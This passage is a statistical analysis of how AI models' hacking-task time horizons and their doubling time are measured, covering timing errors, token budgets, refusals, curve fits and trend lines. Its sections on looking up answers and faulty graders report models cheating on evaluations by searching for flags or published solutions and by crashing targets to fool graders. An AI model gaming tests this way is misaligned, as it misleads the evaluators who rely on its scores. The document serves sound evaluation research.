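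If g is above 1, the recorded times exaggerate how much longer the long tasks take than the short ones, which makes progress look too fast. A g below 1 has the opposite effect. A true doubling time of 5.7 months would appear as 5.2 months with g = 1.1 and as 6.3 months with g = 0.9.

The Lyptus study's 5.7 months, though, is the recorded doubling time, so the true doubling time is 5.7 months multiplied by g, not divided by it.

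| g | Recorded time of a true six-hour task, if one-minute tasks are right | Recorded doubling time, if the true one is 5.7 months | True doubling time, if the recorded one is 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8 hours | 7.1 months | 4.6 months |
| 0.9 | 3.3 hours | 6.3 months | 5.1 months |
| 1.0 | 6 hours | 5.7 months | 5.7 months |
| 1.1 | 10.8 hours | 5.2 months | 6.3 months |
| 1.2 | 19.5 hours | 4.8 months | 6.8 months |

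When tasks run from one minute to six hours, only a fairly large timing error would change the doubling time by 10%. The trend since 2024 is more sensitive to such errors because it covers a shorter range, about 18-fold over two years. Overestimating the length of three-hour tasks by a third, relative to tasks of around ten minutes, would make a true doubling time of 6.3 months appear to be 5.7.

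Errors in the human times may also change in steps, since different benchmarks cover different task lengths. If the 2024 horizons depended on puzzles timed with very fast players, and the 2026 horizons on real vulnerabilities timed with ordinary professionals who are half as fast, one of the roughly 4.2 doublings that the trend implies over two years would be false. Without it, the doubling time would be 7.5 months. This case is extreme, because several benchmarks overlap in length, but it shows why a mixture of human baselines is more worrying than a consistently fast or slow one.

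METR's work probably includes a case where g is above 1. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Its human times are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks with models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates may understate how long outside contractors would take, especially on the easier repairs.

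This could happen if an outsider needs, say, an extra hour to find the way around an unfamiliar program. A repair that takes an insider ten minutes would then take the outsider 70, and a five-hour repair would take six hours. The insider's times differ by a factor of 30 and the outsider's by a factor of about five, which corresponds to a g of about 2. That is roughly the value needed to turn 143 days into 70. Other differences between the two sets of tasks may have contributed, but the size of the effect is plausible.

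The timing errors in the Lyptus study could go in either direction. If only successful attempts counted, or if the experts hesitated to give very long estimates, g would be below 1 and the true doubling time shorter than 5.7 months. If the experts already knew the solutions and forgot how long a newcomer would need to get oriented, their estimates would be too low, especially for short tasks, so g would be above 1 and the true doubling time longer.

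### Checking the times

Professionals could settle much of this by completing a random sample, at every length, of the tasks whose times were estimated. If researchers plot the estimates against the measured times, both on logarithmic scales, the slope of the line is g. They would need several people per task, because chance differences in the measured times flatten the line and make g look too small. They would also have to count an unfinished six-hour attempt as "more than six hours", because discarding it would give the check the same bias as the times it is supposed to test.

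It would take less work to refit the trend using only the tasks that people had completed, then refit it leaving out one benchmark at a time. A large change after removing a single benchmark would suggest a jump in the human times between benchmarks, although it could also mean that that kind of task is unusually easy or hard for models.

Liu and colleagues compare human times with the difficulty inferred from models' results, which has the same ambiguity. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI models as its 30-minute tasks. They assume that the human times are accurate; if so, human time is a poor guide to difficulty in that range. Mistimed tasks could produce the same pattern, and only timing more people could tell the two explanations apart.

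## Running the models and the effect of the token budget

Once researchers have a human completion time for every task, they run each model on the tasks and record its successes and failures. The results depend on the model, the software around it, its instructions, and how long it may keep trying.

### The fifteen models and their test setup

Clark lists the models in the 2026 study:

| Year | Models |
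|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, GPT-5.2 Codex, o3 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, GPT-5.3 Codex |

Five of the models (GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were also in the 2025 trial. None dates from 2023 and only two, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, date from 2024, so the early end of the 5.7-month trend depends heavily on those two.

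A language model only produces text, so it needs software, often called a scaffold, to run its commands and return the results. In the trial, Peters used the simple ReAct scaffold that comes with Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. The model writes down what it will try next, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats.

The Decoder gives the token budget for the 2026 study, but neither it nor Clark describes the scaffold or the tools, or says whether the models could reach the internet. Anyone repeating the study would have to look for these details in the data the group published.

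GPT-2 and GPT-3 can't use tools, so Peters entered zeros for them on all 190 CTFs in the trial. About a third of their results were therefore assumptions, which were probably correct because even the beginners' puzzles require several steps. If a few zeros were wrong, the old models' horizons were too short and progress since 2019 looked faster than it was. Clark and The Decoder do not report whether the 2026 study handled these models the same way, but the 5.7-month trend is unaffected because it excludes them.

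Peters's trial had allowed 25 tool calls on the harder puzzles, which now looks very low. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 recent models on the 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles and allowed up to 1,000 steps or 30 minutes. An average attempt used about 56 tool calls. The trial's limit would have stopped such an attempt less than halfway through, which may partly explain why its best horizon was only six minutes.

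Those attempts also averaged about 3.7 million tokens, nearly twice the main Lyptus budget. Token use grows quickly because a model usually reprocesses the whole record of its attempt at every step. A few very long failures may have raised the average, but two million tokens is not generous for a hard puzzle.

### From 3.1 hours to 10.5

According to the anonymous summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the Lyptus team reran only the tasks the model had failed, with a budget of ten million tokens.

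Rerunning only the failed tasks saves money, but it also gives the model a second attempt at them. If GPT-5.3 Codex has a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its overall chance is 75% even if the extra tokens make no difference. Tasks it solves the first time are not rerun, so a lucky success can never turn into a failure. Some of the increase to 10.5 hours may therefore come from the extra attempt.

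The size of this effect depends on whether the researchers restarted the failed attempts or continued them from where the tokens ran out. Continuing an attempt would give the model no second chance, because it would amount to a single attempt with ten million tokens. Clark, The Decoder and the summary do not report which the researchers did. The summary's word "re-running" suggests a restart, but this is weak evidence.

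Researchers can avoid the problem by running every task at the largest budget and noting when each attempt succeeds. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, use this method. If attempt i succeeds after κᵢ tokens, it counts as a success at every budget of κᵢ or more. The success rate at a budget of t tokens is then

S(t) = (number of attempts with κᵢ ≤ t) / (total number of attempts).

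The scores at two million and ten million tokens come from the same attempts, so they differ only because of the budget.

McFadyen and colleagues applied this to 71 of AISI's hacking tasks, with ten models, five attempts per task and a budget of 50 million tokens. The models included GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6. To check whether a budget B is large enough, the researchers calculate

g = (S(B) − S(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

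which is the gain in percentage points that a tenfold larger budget would bring if the current rate of improvement continued. They treat anything below one point as a plateau. On the hacking tasks, all ten models were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens, 25 times the main Lyptus budget.

GPT-5.3 Codex's gain is also about as large as one would expect from AISI's results. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI found that a 20-fold increase in the budget lengthened the horizon of the best models from roughly two hours to 14, a factor of about 1.6 for each doubling of the budget. The factor in the Lyptus study is about 1.7. AISI used 80% horizons and different tasks, so the match could be a coincidence, but it makes the second chance less likely to explain most of the increase.

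### How a fixed budget can bend the trend

According to The Decoder, the Lyptus researchers think the result means they are still underestimating the rate of progress. The rerun supports a narrower conclusion, that 3.1 hours is a lower bound on GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon. If a larger budget multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor, the trend line would move up but the doubling time would stay the same. The rate is an underestimate only if newer models gain proportionally more than older ones, but Clark and The Decoder report a rerun for just one model.

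Newer models should gain more from extra tokens. Older models get stuck more often, and extra tokens then only prolong a failed attempt. Newer models recover better from mistakes, so they are more likely to be making progress when the tokens run out.

The cap also affects long tasks most. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed with the time the task takes a person. A task that takes a person a minute requires thousands of tokens, and one that takes an hour requires millions. A two-million-token cap therefore cuts off many of the tasks that take a person several hours, which only the newest models had much chance of completing.

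But a tight token cap can also make progress look faster than it would under a generous cap. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models need fewer tokens for the hacking tasks they can solve, so a newer model may solve a task under a tight cap that an older model could have solved with more tokens.

AISI's results suggest that the first effect is larger. For models released over the previous year, the trend in its hacking horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The exact figure is uncertain. AISI had earlier said that the longest task in its set was 12 hours long, so a horizon of 14 hours is probably an extrapolation.

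If the Lyptus trend also became 60% steeper, its doubling time would fall from 5.7 months to about 3.6. That is a lot to assume, because the 60% figure comes from a different set of tasks and a much larger increase in the budget. The Lyptus figures also allow a rough estimate. A doubling time of 5.7 months means 4.2 doublings in two years, and the increase in GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours adds almost 1.8 more. If the models at the start of those two years gained nothing from ten million tokens, the best horizon would have doubled about six times, or once every four months. If they gained as much as GPT-5.3 Codex, the doubling time would still be 5.7 months. With a ten-million-token budget, the doubling time is probably between four and 5.7 months.

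The trend at two million tokens is still valid as a narrower measure of how quickly models are improving within that budget. Every model gets the same allowance, so the comparison is reasonably fair, although the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts. If each model got as many tokens as it could use, the trend would combine better models with higher spending. Some cap may also be necessary to calculate horizons at all, since AISI found that its success rates were too high to do so without one.

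Plotting GPT-5.3 Codex at 10.5 hours alongside older models run with two million tokens would be a mistake, because it would attribute the whole effect of its larger token budget to the model itself.

### What larger budgets cost

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) reports an experiment with much larger token budgets. Heelan built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and asked them to write exploits for a previously unknown vulnerability in a small program that runs JavaScript code. The six scenarios had different defences and goals. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and a run that used all 30 million cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

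GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, and together they produced more than 40 distinct exploits. Most challenges took less than an hour. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, but Heelan had four agents working in parallel, so the total cost was closer to $150. A two-million-token cap would have stopped the successful run after 4% of its tokens.

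Heelan's money ran out before the models' results stopped improving with more tokens. Still, the experiment was well suited to large budgets, because a program could immediately check whether an exploit worked. The target was also at least ten times less complex than the equivalent part of a major web browser.

At Heelan's rate of about a dollar per million tokens, the Lyptus study would have faced these costs if every attempt had used its whole budget:

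| Token budget | One attempt at all 291 tasks | The same for 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $582 | $8,730 |
| 10 million | $2,910 | $43,650 |
| 50 million | $14,550 | $218,250 |

Actual costs would be lower, since many attempts end early and some models are cheaper. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average of about $10 per run with a 50-million-token limit, and a maximum below $60. But several attempts per task would multiply the totals, and the $73,000 in Lyptus grants also had to cover the security professionals and a second project. Cost is a plausible reason why Lyptus used the larger budget on only one model's failures.

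AISI ran its tests alongside Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts at $5 each produce one success, and ten at $10 each produce four. The larger budget costs $25 per success instead of $50. Beyond some point the cost per success rises again, because the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that would fail anyway.

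In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3 Codex didn't complete any scenario that linked several stages of an attack, even with a large budget of up to 1,000 tool calls per run. It also had web search and OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI. On separate, well-defined tasks, it scored 86% in network security, 72% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% in avoiding detection. Irregular doesn't report how long the tasks take humans, so its results can't be converted into a time horizon. They are still evidence against reading "10.5 hours" as the length of a whole operation the model could carry out.

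Irregular also judged GPT-5.3 Codex broadly similar to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Codex. But it ran the two older models with its own scaffold and the new one with Codex CLI, so the change of scaffold may have hidden a difference between the models. Irregular had already acknowledged in its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2 Codex that finding the model's upper limit might require other scaffolds and prompts.

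### Refusals and weak prompts

Developers train their models to refuse some hacking requests and use filters to block others. If a refused task counts as a failure, the model's horizon comes out too short.

This is likely to affect the newest models most, which would make progress look slower than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* describes the model as the first that the company launched with the safeguards it reserves for "High" capability in cybersecurity. Those safeguards could have blocked some of the Lyptus team's requests, but it is unclear whether they did, because Clark and The Decoder do not mention any refusals. AISI disables some safety filters in its own hacking tests, according to its *Incident Report*.

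Evaluators without that kind of access can search the logs for refusals and for attempts that end suspiciously early. Kouremetis and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4.20, under one set of instructions, ended 18 of its 23 attempts within six messages and often never used a tool. They excluded these results instead of counting them as failures.

Weak prompts and scaffolds also shorten horizons. A model capable of solving a task may still fail because it misinterprets the instructions or uses a tool incorrectly. Submission rules also affect success rates. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than once, success on a set of command-line tasks rose by about ten percentage points.

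The effect on the trend depends on which models' scores fall most. If researchers refine their prompts using only the newest models, the older ones will do worse than they could have, and progress will look too fast. Researchers could detect much of this by trying several prompts on practice tasks, with both old and new models, or by reading failed attempts. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate doesn't show how a model got its result, and that the test software may have bugs.

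### Looking up the answer

If a model looks up published solutions, its measured horizon will be too long. Kouremetis and colleagues gave their models web search and checked every attempt for cheating, either by searching for published solutions or by searching the model's own practice machine for the flag.

The researchers ran each task three times per model: once with no rule against cheating, once with a short rule, and once with a detailed warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The table's totals exclude Grok 4.20 so that each row covers the same 21 models and 483 attempts.

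| Instructions | All passes | Passes without cheating | Opus 4.6: passes (without cheating) | Sonnet 4.6: passes (without cheating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 205 | 130 | 20 (15) | 14 (10) |
| Short rule | 204 | 174 | 17 (12) | 10 (9) |
| Detailed warning | 181 | 173 | 18 (17) | 12 (11) |

With no rule, 37% of passes across all 22 models involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to inflated scores, which probably overstates the inflation. Under the short rule, the models passed almost exactly as many tasks in total and about 36% without cheating, so many of the models that took a shortcut could evidently have solved the task properly. Cheating therefore seems to have added around six percentage points rather than 15.

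Other evaluators have found much less cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that models solved a Cybench task by cheating in at least 0.3% of the logs held by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They counted only cheating that led to a success, and divided by all attempts, including failed ones. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass with signs of cheating and gave their models a dedicated search tool, both of which would raise their figure.

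AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. If successful cheating follows the same pattern, it would lengthen recent models' horizons without changing the 5.7-month doubling time much. Cheating could make the 9.8-month figure too short, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 can't search the web.

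Blocking internet access prevents most of this, but solutions can also leak from the test environment. CAISI discovered that models had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file. Evaluators therefore also need to review the logs, usually with help from AI. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which several AI reviewers receive the log, a list of known ways to cheat and the intended solution, and rate their confidence that the model cheated. People then confirm the cases CAISI reports.

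Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI reviewers missed more cheating in logs of over 100 messages, so they added an automatic search for suspicious commands and a human check. Asking the model whether it cheated works poorly, because models in AISI's tests described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

### Faulty graders

An automatic grader can make a horizon too short by rejecting valid answers, or too long by accepting invalid ones. CVE-Bench, the set of attacks on web applications, has accepted invalid answers. In at least 4.8% of CAISI's logs from its own version of the benchmark, models passed without using the intended vulnerability. They overloaded the target until it stopped responding, which worked because the grader checked only whether the target had gone down.

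According to ddkang's *CVE-Bench v2.0*, the benchmark's developers have since made two major fixes that lowered success rates. Clark and The Decoder do not report which version the Lyptus team used. The CVE-Bench tasks in the 2026 study probably take a person two to five hours, so undeserved passes would mainly benefit the strongest models and make the doubling time look too short. Wrongly rejected answers on long tasks would make it look too long.

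Evaluators can test a grader by giving it a known correct solution, which should pass, and an empty attempt, which should fail. They should also check a random sample of real results by hand, including both passes and failures. If they check only the passes, they will miss attempts wrongly marked as failures, and their corrections can only lower the score.

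## From successes and failures to a time horizon

After scoring the runs, researchers have a list of the tasks each model passed and failed. They fit a success curve to each model's list and find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The method comes from the theory of exam scoring, with one important change.

### Exam scoring with a clock

Suppose 200 students sit a mathematics exam with 50 questions. The percentage each student gets right depends partly on which questions happened to be on the paper. Item response theory, the standard approach in educational testing, deals with this by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Peters gives the basic formula for the chance of a correct answer:

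P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the student's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

AI models can take the place of the students and tasks the place of the questions, but the scores have no natural unit, so an extra 0.1 of ability has no clear meaning. Kwa and colleagues solved this by setting each task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time it takes humans, so a model's ability can be expressed in minutes or hours. They also gave each model its own slope. Moss (2026) points out in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that exam scorers normally give each question a slope instead.

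The success curve is then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log₂ H − log₂ T)

where p is the model's chance of success, T is the task's human time, H is the model's time horizon and b is the slope. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. It is zero when success and failure are equally likely, which happens when T = H. Every halving of the human time adds b to the log-odds. METR has also written the formula with natural logarithms of the two times. Multiplying the slope in that version by 0.693 gives b.

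A computer fits the curve by searching for the values of H and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. For the nine models in the 2025 trial, Peters reports a McFadden pseudo-R² of 0.25 to 0.40, which usually counts as a good fit. A value of zero would mean that human time doesn't help to predict success at all.

### 3.2 hours, 39 minutes or 16 hours

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 3.2 hours. The Decoder doesn't report the slope of the model's curve, so the following example uses b = 0.6, which is close to the slopes METR found for software tasks.

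A 48-minute task is two halvings shorter than 3.2 hours. The log-odds are therefore 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Human time | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 48 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 1.6 hours | 0.6 | 65% |
| 3.2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 6.4 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 12.8 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

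To find the horizon for some other success rate p, solve the formula for T:

T = H × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / b)

An 80% success rate has log-odds of 1.39, which at this slope means halving the task length 2.31 times. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of 3.2 hours, or 39 minutes. The 20% horizon is 16 hours, but that is well beyond the longest tasks in the study.

Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 3.2 hours at a 50% success rate and 39 minutes at 80%. Researchers usually prefer 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate. AISI prefers 80% for its hacking tests, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. On a curve with b = 0.6, that would be a 50% horizon of about 79 minutes. Comparing AISI's 16 minutes with the Lyptus study's 3.2 hours would therefore exaggerate the difference fivefold, and the tasks were also different.

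The growth rate is much less sensitive to this choice. On METR's software tasks, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for hacking at both levels. The rates are similar because, in the formula, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon if b stays the same, so both double together.

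If newer models had flatter curves, the 80% horizon would grow more slowly than the 50% horizon. Suppose the slope b fell from 0.7 to 0.5 over two years while the 50% horizon doubled every 5.7 months. The 80% horizon would start at about a quarter of the 50% horizon and end at about a seventh, and it would double every seven months.

An 80% horizon is also not a fully separate measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit a model's results on short and long tasks independently. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that a model that improves on very long tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon, because its curve becomes flatter. The post recommends a more flexible curve when there are enough tasks to fit one.

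### Careless failures and noisy times

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% therefore carries a large penalty, which the computer reduces by flattening the whole curve. For a strong model, this raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an example using Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. When the analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

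The Lyptus study could easily have the same problem. Its shortest tasks are terminal commands, which an AI grader judged in the trial. If the grader rejected a few correct commands in 2026, the curves for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex would be too flat and their 50% horizons probably too long.

Random errors in the human times also flatten the curve. Some tasks labelled as three hours take one hour and others take nine, so success falls less sharply with the labelled time than with the true one. METR found that 80% of its expert estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest labels are especially likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length can place it among the longest. One attempt to correct for this reduced Opus 4.6's horizon on software tasks by about 36%, but the analyst could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. Most of the long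 human times in the Lyptus study are probably estimates, so its top horizons may also be somewhat too long.

METR also found that a term in its code, meant to stabilise the fit, had been making every curve slightly too flat. Correcting this mistake in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Code adapted from the older version may still contain the term and is worth checking.

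These choices rarely move a horizon outside its margin of error. METR tried about ten alternative curves on Opus 4.6, and the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. A logistic curve with a single slope for all models best predicted results on unseen tasks. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was much wider than the differences between curves, running from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, mainly because a different selection of tasks could have given a very different horizon. The Decoder gives the Lyptus horizons without a range.

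The slope would be fairly gentle even if every task were timed perfectly, because tasks of equal length differ so much in difficulty. Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. This affects what "80%" means, because a model might succeed 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty but less often on a random task of the same length, since the very hard ones lower the success rate.

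Moss calculated that the 80% horizon for a random task was about ten times shorter, and at first thought METR was reporting the more flattering figure. METR staff replied that their curve already includes the hard and easy tasks at each length, so it is closer to the figure for a random task, and Moss withdrew the criticism. A statistician who works with METR also ran a similar analysis and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, so Moss's much shorter ones are doubtful.

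### How much a second attempt could add

The success curve also helps to interpret GPT-5.3 Codex's jump from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, when the researchers reran its failed tasks with ten million tokens. Suppose that the extra tokens made no difference, that every failed task started again from the beginning, and that the second attempt was independent of the first. The model would fail a task only by failing twice, so its overall chance of success would be

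1 − (1 − p)²

This reaches 50% when p is 29.3%, for which the log-odds are −0.88. With b = 0.6, the original curve reaches that level 0.88 / 0.6 = 1.47 doublings beyond the horizon. The new horizon would be 3.1 × 2^1.47, or about 8.6 hours.

A second attempt alone could, in principle, account for most of the increase. How much it adds depends on the slope, because on a flat curve the model still has a fair chance on tasks far beyond its horizon. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, as on METR's software tasks, a second attempt would raise the 50% horizon to between 7.5 and 9.7 hours. With a slope of b = 0.5, it would reach 10.5 hours, and luck could explain the whole jump.

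For any given slope, though, this calculation gives an upper bound on the effect of luck, because attempts at the same task are not independent. If a model fails a task once, the task is probably hard for it. Nguyen and Fithian looked at the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, where one model attempts one task several times. In 83% of the sets, the runs all succeeded or all failed. That share would have been only about 60% if the runs had been independent, with the success rates that the curves predict.

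METR found that GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon, which allows a rough correction for the correlation between attempts. If each attempt at those tasks had a 50% chance of success, retrying the failures would raise the overall success rate from 50% to 58%, compared with 75% if attempts were independent. With the same correlation at every task length and b = 0.6, a second attempt would lengthen a 3.1-hour horizon to about 4.5 hours.

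Counted in doublings, that would be roughly a third of the increase to 10.5 hours, and the extra tokens would explain the rest. The correction comes from software tasks, so it is only a rough guide. If the Lyptus team continued the failed attempts instead of restarting them, none of the increase came from a second attempt.

### Equal multiples may not be equal gains

The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 software tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible one:

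ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − b × f(log₂ T)

Here α is the model's ability, and f is a spline, a smooth curve made by joining several simpler ones. The same f converts human time into difficulty for every AI model. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to the original one. A more elaborate version also accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length and for the correlation between repeated runs.

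METR had already grouped its tasks into 79 families of similar tasks. To compare the curves fairly, Nguyen and Fithian used each one to predict the results for families they had left out of the fitting. Both flexible versions scored better than the straight line on all 12 measures.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a horizon from three minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger gain.

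For example, suppose a model has a four-minute horizon and succeeds on 20% of one-hour tasks. With b = 0.6 and a straight line, increasing its horizon to 16 minutes requires adding 1.2 to its log-odds on every task, which would raise its success on one-hour tasks to 45%. If difficulty rises only a quarter as fast between four and 16 minutes, adding 0.3 is enough to quadruple the horizon, but success on one-hour tasks rises only to 25%.

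The correction mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moves some of them outside METR's original 95% interval. For the strongest models, the straight and flexible curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially. Their estimates of ability, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so METR's straight-line method may have measured ability quite well even where the figure in minutes was wrong.

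Nguyen and Fithian did not test hacking tasks. If those have a similar flat stretch, it would most affect the start of the 5.7-month trend. At that rate, a horizon of 3.2 hours would have been about ten minutes two years earlier, so the 2024 models were probably in the affected range. A small error in measuring their ability could then make a true horizon of five or 20 minutes look like ten. If only the starting point were wrong, by up to a factor of two, the doubling time would be between about 4.6 and 7.5 months.

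The hacking tasks could also have a steep stretch there. According to the unsigned summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, tasks of two to 30 minutes consist only of the longest terminal commands and most of the beginners' puzzles. Solving a puzzle in many steps may be much harder than writing one command, in which case the models' progress through that range would look slower than it was. Because the Lyptus group has published its data, other researchers could check this by plotting each task's difficulty, inferred from which models solved it, against its human time, though the result would be less precise with 15 models than with 26.

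### Why success falls with length

The logistic curve describes the decline in success without explaining it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation: a model has the same chance of going wrong in each minute of human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance,

p = 2^(−T/H)

and the time horizon is its half-life. This would happen if a long task were a chain of steps and a mistake in any one of them ruined the whole. A model with an even chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

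Ord's curve needs one number per model, and in Ord's informal comparison it fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, which needs two. It also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate, since halving the chance of failure per minute doubles both. The idea suits hacking in one respect, because a single wrong step can ruin an attack, but in a practice system the solver can often retry a failed step. Ord left open whether the account applies beyond METR's tasks.

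People did not fit the pattern even in the original data. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but theirs was above 20%. Ord noted that this could come from combining people of different abilities.

Hamilton (2026) then tested the idea on AI models by adding a second number, k:

p = 2^(−(T/H)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's curve. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that AI agents probably don't have a single half-life.

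One interpretation is that a model which gets through the early steps has understood the task and is less likely to fail later. But the same pattern would appear if each task had its own constant failure rate. A model would hardly ever complete very long tasks with high failure rates, so its successes at that length would come from tasks with low ones, and the average would fall more slowly than a single half-life predicts. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and the wide spread in difficulty that Moss found makes it quite likely. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from pass rates on tasks of different lengths. They would have to record when models go wrong within long tasks.

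The three curves give similar results near the horizon and very different ones far from it. For a model with a 3.2-hour horizon, they predict:

| | Logistic, b = 0.6 | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 6-minute tasks | 95% | 98% | 92% |
| Success on 48-minute tasks | 77% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on 12.8-hour tasks | 23% | 6% | 20% |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 62 minutes | 29 minutes |
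| 99% horizon | 57 seconds | 2.8 minutes | 10 seconds |

With a constant failure rate, an independent second attempt would lengthen a 3.1-hour horizon to 5.5 hours instead of 8.6.

Hamilton compared the logistic curve with the falling-rate curve on 14 models, and each curve fitted seven of the models better. But according to Ord, the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the falling-rate curve. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. The Lyptus study had 291 tasks across all lengths.

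## From time horizons to a doubling time

Every model now has a time horizon and a release date. To get a doubling time, researchers take the base-2 logarithm of each horizon, plot it against the date and fit a straight line:

log₂ H = a + s × t

Here H is the time horizon, t is the release date in months, a sets the height of the line and s is its slope. Adding one to log₂ H doubles the horizon, so s is the number of doublings per month and the doubling time is 1/s. A doubling time of 9.8 months means a slope of 0.102, and 5.7 months means 0.175.

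The usual method of choosing the line, least squares, minimises the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. It gives

s = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where yᵢ is log₂ of model i's horizon, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models in the fit. Each horizon counts in proportion to how far the model's release date is from the average date. A model from the middle of the period therefore barely affects the slope, while the oldest and newest models can change it a lot.

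The horizon calculations don't use release dates, so exponential growth is an observed result rather than an assumption built into the success curves. Nguyen and Fithian make the same point about METR's software trend.

### Which models each line rests on

Fitting a trend to the best models requires a rule for choosing them. AISI fits its own trend to the most capable models at any given time. Clark and The Decoder do not report the Lyptus team's rule, the number of models behind each line, or a confidence interval for either doubling time. They give horizons for only three models, GPT-2, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, so redoing the fit requires the group's published data.

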